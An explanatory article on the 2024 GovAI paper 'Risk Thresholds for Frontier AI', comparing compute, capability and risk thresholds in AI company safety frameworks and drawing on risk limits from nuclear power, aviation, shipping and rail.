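# "Risk thresholds for frontier AI": the 2024 GovAI paper and its reception

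## The paper and the three kinds of threshold it compares

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that people will accept from an activity. Regulators have long used such limits for nuclear power stations and aircraft. On 20 June 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They asked whether such limits could also work for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Their practical concern was how an AI company should decide that a model is too risky to build or release.

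The paper is a conceptual analysis and includes no experiment. Koessler and colleagues define their terms, give arguments for and against several uses of risk thresholds, and review practice in other industries. They call this review non-systematic, so it offers useful examples but can't show how common a practice is. They also disclose that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company. This interest is relevant because the paper ends by advising companies to keep deciding mainly by the kind of threshold that the leading ones already had, though readers can check the argument themselves.

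### The promise made in Seoul

The paper came out a month after the AI Seoul Summit. On the summit's first day, 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had signed a set of voluntary promises. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

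The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) centres on thresholds. The companies that signed it were to set out the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They were also to explain how they had chosen that point and monitor how close a model had come to it. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

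The value of that last promise depends on what a company measures and where it draws the line, and the signatories were fairly free to decide both. They agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Under a closing note, they could define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, so long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. A company could therefore keep the promise by using a list of dangerous capabilities as its thresholds, without estimating any likelihoods.

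Governments at the summit also conflated the two ideas. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", which included deciding when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

When the paper appeared, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks with capability thresholds, and the oldest was nine months old. (METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.) So most of the signatories had less than a year to choose a kind of threshold, and the paper is in effect advice on that choice.

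### Risk

Koessler and colleagues use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an accident that kills 10,000 people comes to ten expected deaths a year, and so does a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills 100. A regulator may still find one of these acceptable and the other not, which is a reason to state both likelihood and severity in a threshold, not only their product.

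The likelihood of harm from an AI model depends on a chain of events. For a biological attack, the model must be able to give real help, someone who wants to do harm must have access to it, the safeguards must fail, and the attacker must complete the steps that the model cannot do for them. A description of such a chain is called a risk model. Compute, capability and risk thresholds differ in how far along the chain a company has to look to tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

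### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a model gets extra scrutiny. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by every token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about

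6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Compute is attractive mainly because the developer knows both inputs before training starts, so a company or regulator can tell in advance, without testing, which models will cross the threshold.

The model in that example would exceed the threshold in European law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's page for *Article 51* still gives that figure in its text of 27 July 2026. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls the figure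 an "initial threshold" that the authorities should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with benchmarks of capability.

The United States once had a similar rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

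Training compute is a weak indicator of harm. Cohere, in *The Limits of Thresholds*, pointed out that a model's abilities also depend on its data quality, its architecture and what developers do to it after the main training run. Risk depends on other factors too, including the setting in which people use the model. Cohere trains models itself and has a stake in how regulators classify them, but Koessler and colleagues agree with it on this point and regard training compute as a very poor proxy for risk. They would keep it as a first filter, an easy way to identify models that deserve a closer look and some precautions in the meantime.

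### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safety measures. The developer checks whether a model has reached it by running model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a test in which biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and OpenAI's GPT model. If the group with GPT does no better, that counts as evidence for the lowest of the company's four levels.

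Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) describes a ladder of "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories. A model reaches the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate across a listed set of tasks. It also counted abilities that someone could add to the model for less than 1% of its training cost. Once a model reaches ASL-3, Anthropic must protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so well that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to steal them. It must also put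 the model through intensive expert testing before release. If Anthropic cannot meet such requirements in time, it must pause.

Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that the company first identifies how a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. They called these minimums Critical Capability Levels and set them in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. "Early warning" evaluations are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels. By April 2026 the framework had been updated to version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

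Capability is a better guide to harm than compute because the evaluator examines the trained model itself rather than the resources used to train it. Capability is also easier to assess than risk, since the evaluator does not have to predict how many people will attempt an attack or how well the police and hospitals will respond. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues make capability thresholds the main test of whether a company must add safety measures before a high-stakes step such as release.

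Measuring capability is easier only in relative terms. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its own evaluations for weapons risks were "fundamentally difficult" and that experts disagreed about the threats. Even an accurate measurement of capability doesn't determine risk. If one copy of a model is available only to a few vetted laboratories over a monitored connection and another is free for anyone to download, both have the same abilities and cross the same capability thresholds, but their chances of contributing to a catastrophe are very different.

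### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold applies at the end of the chain. The example that Koessler and colleagues give concerns cybercrime: an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals do economic damage of size X. The severity is X and the limit on likelihood is Y. The word "add" matters as well, because it makes this a limit on marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to a stated baseline. Suppose the chance of an attack of that size is 2% a year without the system and Y is 1. A system that brings the chance to 2.5% stays within the limit, and one that brings it to 4% does not. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

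To apply the rule, a company needs to estimate the risk by judging, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe the harm is. The rule would now give different answers for the vetted laboratories and the free download, as it should. In principle, the estimate covers everything relevant to the harm.

Risk thresholds are hard to apply because the risk estimates they depend on are unreliable. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines risk thresholds in much the same way and grants that they offer the most direct link to effects on society. But it calls them "currently challenging to implement", because a general-purpose model has so many uses, good and bad, that reliable estimates are hard to produce. It compares AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability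 of catastrophic failure per flight hour and have the data to check it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. A developers' association has reasons to dislike strict numerical limits, but "Risk thresholds for frontier AI", which favours risk thresholds in principle, also finds the estimates unreliable. It therefore concludes that a company can already use risk thresholds to help choose its capability thresholds in advance (indirect use), but should be slow to let them decide what it does with a particular model (direct use).

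### Risk in name only

OpenAI's vocabulary can mislead here. Its December 2023 framework sorts models into four "risk levels" (low, medium, high and critical) and refers to thresholds between them. It covers four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores medium or below after safeguards, and may continue developing it only if it scores high or below.

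The levels themselves, though, describe ability. A model is "high" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can use software tools to find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help. It is "high" for biological weapons if it gives anyone with basic training in the field meaningfully better help towards making one. OpenAI does discuss severity in its reasons for the levels, noting that a new pathogen of the worst kind could cause millions of deaths. But it doesn't estimate how likely any of this is or say what probability would be too high. Under the GovAI paper's definitions, these are capability thresholds, whatever they are called.

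The score after safeguards comes slightly closer to a measure of risk, since safeguards exist to reduce risk. But OpenAI planned to obtain that score by running the same evaluations on the safeguarded model, so the result shows what a determined user could still get out of it, not how many such users there are. The exception is a remark that restricting a model to trusted users could count as a safeguard. This restriction lowers the likelihood of misuse without changing the model's abilities, so counting it as a safeguard makes sense only to someone who is already thinking about risk. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

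Koessler and colleagues also object more broadly that, in setting capability thresholds, companies asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely it was to do so. The 2023 and 2024 documents largely support this. Google DeepMind looked for the minimum ability a model would need to "play a role" in severe harm, which concerns whether harm is possible. Anthropic came closest to addressing likelihood by making a comparison with search engines and textbooks, but it specified the difference no more exactly than "substantially."

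In OpenAI's scheme, a "high" score after safeguards blocks release for persuasion just as it does for biological weapons. The two may be equally dangerous, but a list of abilities cannot show whether they are. A company that has never said how much risk it will accept also cannot easily explain why it did not set a threshold one step higher or lower.

"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends that companies first define risk thresholds, which state how much risk they will accept, and then use them to help set capability thresholds. For now, it recommends relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead with a particular model.

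## How a risk threshold would guide decisions, and the case for and against it

A company can apply a risk threshold directly to a particular model, or indirectly when it chooses its capability thresholds. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends indirect use now and allows direct use as a supplement.

### Direct use

Using a risk threshold directly follows the usual practice of risk management in other industries. Before a high-stakes step such as a large training run or a release, the company estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. In the simplest version, it may choose any safeguards, provided that the risk falls below the threshold before it goes ahead.

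A company might still be allowed to release a model that crosses the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing it could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. It could also trigger another round of in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. A company can also set two limits, refusing any risk above the higher one and reducing risks between the two as far as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle).

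### Indirect use

Indirect use takes more preparation. The company sets a risk limit, then builds a risk model to estimate how the risk of a particular harm grows with an AI system's capabilities. The level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit becomes the capability threshold, and the company specifies the safeguards that would then bring the risk back below the limit. Testers then only have to find out whether a new system has reached the threshold. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to help decide which safety measures power plants need.

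The risk model would ideally include every way an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Nobody can list them all for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues expect companies to begin with a few important scenarios. For evidence, they point to records of near misses and small-scale harm, and to trends that can be extrapolated.

### An invented example

Suppose a company will let a model add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion. (All the numbers here are invented.) Its analysts expect two serious attempts at such an attack each year and think attackers will use the model in half of them. At capability level A, the model raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The added yearly risk is

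2 × ½ × 0.00005 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

This is half the limit, so a level A model needs no special safeguards. At level B, the model raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.0004:

2 × ½ × 0.0004 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points.

The added risk from a level B model is four times the limit, so the company may release one only with safeguards that stop at least 75% of that risk. The company would set its capability threshold between levels A and B, at the ability that produces an increase of 0.0001 per attempt, which corresponds to the limit.

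If the estimates for levels A and B could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the company could follow its rule exactly and still not know whether it had kept within its limit. The true figure for level B might be 0.004 points, which is within the limit without any safeguards. It might also be 0.4 points, and then safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of the added risk. Safeguards that stop only 75% would leave 0.1 points, ten times what the company said it would accept. Level A could also be over the limit, since ten times its estimate of 0.005 points is 0.05.

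This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, whether used directly or indirectly, until estimates become more reliable. A company deciding whether to release a model would weigh the risk estimate together with its capability thresholds and other considerations, such as whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. When setting capability thresholds, it would also draw on expert judgement and on principles of safe design such as redundancy. It might even keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, because the capabilities bring large benefits or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible advice for a conscientious company, but a less conscientious one could abuse it, because there is nearly always a good reason to distrust estimates this uncertain.

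A stricter response would be to add a safety margin. The company in the example would have to set its capability threshold at an increase of 0.00001 per attempt to stay within the limit even if its estimates were ten times too low. Level A would then need safeguards too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies often leave out such margins when they apply their capability thresholds.

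### The case for a limit

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for setting a limit on risk even though the estimates are so poor. They consider the most important to be that a risk threshold refers directly to harm to society. A threshold on compute or capability, however, may hold back a harmless model.

Risk thresholds also let a company compare different risks in a shared unit. If it measures its cyber and biological risks in expected deaths or in dollars, it can hold both to the same standard and divide its safety spending accordingly. Without a shared unit, it might unknowingly set a strict capability threshold for autonomy and a lax one for persuasion. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates alone would make this comparison possible. But their third argument is that a company will find an estimate harder to ignore if it has promised to act above a certain figure.

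The fourth argument is that setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it measures is acceptable. The company has a strong incentive to decide this once it has a finished model and has spent heavily on training it.

The fifth argument applies mainly to regulators. AI safeguards are changing quickly, and a law that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date. A risk threshold lets companies choose their safeguards and gives them a reason to find cheaper or more effective ones. But it also makes more work for the regulator, which has to check each company's risk estimates and may need to make its own.

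### The case against, with replies

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the main argument against their proposal. Few incidents have been recorded, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's vulnerabilities. Their reply effectively concedes this objection for now. They argue that methods can improve, that companies and regulators should collect data on near misses, and that decisions should meanwhile rely on estimates only as much as their reliability warrants.

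Some critics compare a general-purpose model to electricity, whose suppliers cannot foresee all its uses or answer for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that criminal and civil law already deal with this problem, since causing a harm does not always make someone liable for it. Regulators could likewise specify which effects count towards the threshold. The case for counting an effect is strongest when a single event could do large-scale harm and there is no downstream developer to hold accountable. The reply works well for a billion-dollar cyberattack but is less helpful for harms that build up slowly across many products.

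People also disagree about values. Whoever sets a risk threshold has to decide how much a human life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They see the difficulty of making them as a reason to begin public discussion early.

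The remaining objection is that a risk threshold gives companies a motive to underestimate risk, which weakens the argument about timing.

### Pressure on the estimate

If the limit is fixed in advance, a company that wants to release its model will find the risk estimate the easiest thing to change. In the invented example, the level B model's added risk is four times the limit. Suppose the analysts assume that attackers will use the model in a quarter of attempts instead of half, and that it raises the chance of success by 0.0002 instead of 0.0004. The added risk drops to 0.01 points, and the model passes with no safeguards. The analysts could halve both inputs without lying, because these are small changes when the estimate could be wrong tenfold.

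As remedies, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest that companies could split a risk into stages and give each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge how much the model helps with the initial idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on up to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate.

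These remedies are weak if the company chooses the assessors and the scenarios and decides how to combine the answers. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer picked and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the audit's scope and could sometimes veto publication of unfavorable results.

Still, moving the pressure from the limit to the estimate is some progress. How often attackers use a model is a question of fact, and an outsider who sees the company's figure can dispute it with evidence. A bare statement that the risk was acceptable gives outsiders much less to work with. But this helps only if the company publishes its estimate, because a published limit with a secret estimate would mainly reassure people.

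### Can weak estimates set capability thresholds?

The case for indirect use also has a gap. Estimates that are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model may also be too unreliable to decide where its capability thresholds should be, because both uses need the same kind of risk model with the same uncertain inputs. Indirect use may even need harder estimates, because the company has to judge the danger of abilities that no model has yet.

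Koessler and colleagues answer that the risk estimate is only one consideration in either case, and that the two uses can offset each other's weaknesses. Capability thresholds rely on model evaluations, whose results are less uncertain than risk estimates, although Anthropic conceded in 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed one of its own thresholds. Checking risk directly can reveal that a capability threshold is poorly set or outdated.

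Good testing shows whether a model has reached level B, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate of how dangerous level B is. If that estimate was ten times too low, the company will be testing for the wrong capability level, however carefully it tests.

Two other arguments for indirect use are stronger. First, a company can set capability thresholds when it has no finished model waiting for release, so it is under less pressure and outsiders have time to review its reasoning. Second, some comparisons between risk estimates are accurate even when the estimates themselves are wrong. If the analysts in the example have the number of attempts wrong by a factor of ten, both totals will be wrong by the same factor, but level B will still be eight times as dangerous as level A. Analysts can therefore use a rough risk model to rank levels of ability within one kind of attack, even if they can't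 use it to determine at which level the risk becomes unacceptable. The model is less useful for comparing cyber risks with biological ones, because the errors in those estimates have different causes and don't cancel. This also weakens the argument about consistent safety spending.

### Risk estimates since 2024

Several groups have since tried to build the risk models that indirect use requires. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted a whole risk-management framework from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the risk estimate. They multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone then misuses it and the probability that harm follows. They use bands that span orders of magnitude instead of exact figures. The bands reflect the uncertainty, but levels A and B in the example could easily fall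 into the same band.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to produce numbers that a company or regulator could compare with a risk threshold. Experts give a best guess and a range for each input, such as how often attackers try and how much damage a successful attack does. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

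A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed its figures.

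In the risk models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase was much less clear. For the ransomware scenario, which both people and AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is a problem for setting thresholds for future AI systems. Murray and colleagues recommend using their numbers to rank risks, but advise against using the exact values to make decisions.

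They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and they left out new defences that potential victims might adopt. Their models therefore cannot yet be used to work out which safeguards would bring a risk back under a limit, which is the last step of indirect use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sketches a network of linked probabilities that includes defences such as email filters, but only as an illustration for phishing.

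Indirect use requires estimates of how much risk changes once AI reaches a particular ability, and forecasters have made such estimates for biological risks. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters considered human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti of GovAI studied epidemics caused by a lone attacker. If AI added ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Both increases are roughly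 one percentage point, a hundred times the limit in the invented cyber example, though both estimates rely heavily on expert judgement.

Such forecasts are hard to check because the events are so rare, but forecasts of a single step can be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. This is a problem for risk models that rely on specialist panels. After participants saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the overall biological risk moved closer together, though they could agree and still be wrong.

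Broad surveys are less useful for setting thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and estimated that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. These figures are for AI as a whole, but a company needs to know how much risk its own model would add.

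Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, came closest to fully testing indirect use. Citing the GovAI paper as their guide, they tried to derive minimum capability thresholds that all companies could share. For cyber risk, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and added their own assumptions about how AI changes the number and success of attacks. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion in expected harm a year.

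The starting figure has a tenfold interval, so the result does too, ranging from about $14 billion to $136 billion before any uncertainty in the other assumptions is counted. Even the low end is far above the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues used as a reference point. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough when the result is far from the limit, unless the other assumptions are badly wrong. It was not good enough to settle whether the company could safely offer the model to vetted customers, which was a closer call and depended on the inputs chosen.

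The dollar figures did not determine the capability threshold either. Anterola and colleagues proposed requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues say the threshold would stand even if their harm estimates changed, because it rests on this jump in test results. The risk model only gave them a reason to worry about the ability. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to propose any threshold, because tests barely measure some of the most important practical stages of an attack.

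## How high to set the limit: lessons from nuclear power, aviation and other industries

Setting a risk threshold means deciding which harms count towards it and how much risk of them is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on either question, so they looked at how regulators had answered both for reactors, aircraft, ships and rockets.

### Which harms count

All else equal, a limit on one scenario should be stricter than a limit on many, because one scenario makes up only part of the total risk. For example, an older text of the US Code of Federal Regulations set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each allowing 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million launches for all three combined, according to LegalFix's copy of the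 later rule.

The total allowed risk hardly changed, since the three old limits of 30 in a million added up to 90 in a million and the new single limit is 100 in a million. But one danger can now account for all of the allowed risk. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from gas or blast would have failed the old rule but passes the new one. An AI company has the same choice between one overall limit and separate limits for cyberattacks, biological attacks and so on. If it chooses separate limits and keeps adding scenarios without tightening the limits, the total risk it accepts will grow.

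The launch limits are expected numbers of casualties, not probabilities, and the current rule, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still measures collective risk this way. The limits apply to each launch separately, so the public's total risk rises with the number of launches. A limit on each AI model would have the same weakness if companies released new models every few weeks.

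A threshold also needs a time period. Regulators limit aviation risk per flight-hour and nuclear risk per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A one-year limit would not count an attack planned with a model's help in the first year and carried out in the third.

The area in which to count risk is easier to define for a power station than for an AI model. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear safety goals that cover the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. These distances come from a 1983 trial policy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the 1-mile distance in its final 1986 policy but cut the 50 miles to 10, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety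 Goal Policy* (2025). A cyberattack can hit a target in any country, so a threshold for AI may have to cover the whole world.

Finally, a threshold needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Since a general-purpose model contributes slightly to very many events, they suggest that a threshold might count only direct effects. It would then include harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

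### Marginal risk and the baseline

For risks that existed before AI, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the risk that AI adds. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. It could be a world without current AI, a world with rivals' models, or a world that also includes the company's own earlier models. In the invented case used earlier, the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 2% without AI, and a model may add at most 1 percentage point. Suppose one company releases a model that raises the chance to 2.9%, and a second company takes 2.9% as its baseline and raises the chance to 3.8%. After ten such releases the chance is 11%, although every company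 has stayed within its limit.

With a fixed baseline of 2%, the second release would break the limit, because it would bring the total increase to 1.8 points. But the first company would then have used most of an allowance that all companies share, and somebody would have to decide how to divide it.

The problem gets worse if companies also count models that they expect their rivals to release. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that criminals will soon have the other's model anyway, so its own release adds almost no risk. Both would pass the but-for test, and the public would still face the full increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and they ask for a clear definition of the baseline without choosing one. A single company can't fix this by measuring more carefully, because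 the baseline depends on what the other companies do.

### Two limits and the zone between them

Koessler and colleagues quote safety limits from aviation and nuclear power. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The aviation number is 100,000 times smaller than the upper nuclear one, but it applies to each hour of flight, so an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year. The failure could also kill everyone on board, while the nuclear figure is the risk to one person.

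Between the two British limits, an operator must reduce the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle goes back to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Critics think it is vague and can lead to harmful caution and hold back innovation. Regulators can make it more precise by setting how much an operator should spend to save a life. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a spending limit of $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death.

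Other organisations use similar zones. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey prepared by Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the London Underground has the same two limits for its passengers but lets its staff face a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. The International Maritime Organization also sets the maximum risk for ships' crews at ten times that for passengers. The limits for the general public are the better comparison for AI, because workers have chosen a dangerous job and may have training for it, while most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk.

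Even those limits don't transfer easily to a technology with worldwide reach. If an AI system added a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each of 8 billion people, each person's risk would be at the level Britain calls broadly acceptable, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. Many regulators therefore also set societal limits, which concern accidents that kill several people at once.

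### Choosing the level

Some regulators start from risks that people already accept. British officials looked at everyday activities such as driving, and American officials compared nuclear power with coal. Advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two. This comparison worked because both kinds of plant produce electricity, but AI has no such obvious alternative to be compared with.

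Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Similarly, when Sandia proposed limits for trains carrying natural gas, it reviewed rules from around the world and adapted a standard for gas plants, partly because the numbers were in the middle of the range. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, no mathematical model can determine whether a given level of risk is acceptable.

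A few regulators have attempted a systematic cost-benefit analysis, most notably in shipping. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this kind of analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. But they point out that revenue would miss much of the value of some benefits, such as a fundamental scientific advance.

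Such an analysis involves three trade-offs. Larger benefits justify a looser limit, though it is hard to say how many scientific advances would make up for a given amount of discrimination or disinformation. Expensive safeguards can also justify a looser limit, or the regulator can keep the limit fixed and consider costs only in the ALARP zone. Uncertainty can justify a looser limit if the regulator worries most about blocking a useful product, or a stricter one, with a margin of safety, if it worries most about missing a disaster. Koessler and colleagues favour larger margins for severe and irreversible harms. They would rather have regulators than companies make these choices, because the public bears the risk.

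### Accidents that kill a thousand people

Copying gives no single answer for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They took this range from the Federal Railroad Administration survey, whose formulas give these yearly limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more:

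| Rule | What it covers | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| US standard for liquefied natural gas | Gas plants | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | Fixed installations | 1 in a billion | No separate limit |
| Switzerland | Fixed installations and 100-metre sections of road tunnel | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

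Koessler and colleagues give the British acceptable level as 1 in a million, but the survey's formula yields 1 in 10 million. The gap between Britain and Switzerland is still ten-thousandfold, partly because of scope. The Swiss limit applies to each 100-metre section of a tunnel, so a 10-kilometre tunnel is allowed 100 times the risk shown in the table. A company that copied the Swiss number without its scope would be adopting a different rule.

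The rest of the gap comes largely from attitudes to big accidents. Under the British formula, the tolerated probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. The Dutch nuclear rule is harsher. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by N², for an accident that kills 10 × N people:

- 10 deaths (N = 1): 10⁻⁵ a year, or 0.0001 expected deaths
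- 100 deaths (N = 10): 10⁻⁷ a year, or 0.00001 expected deaths
- 1,000 deaths (N = 100): 10⁻⁹ a year, or 0.000001 expected deaths

If an accident would kill ten times as many people, the tolerated probability is a hundred times lower, so the tolerated expected deaths are ten times lower. The tolerated probability therefore falls with the square of the number of deaths, not exponentially, as Koessler and colleagues describe it.

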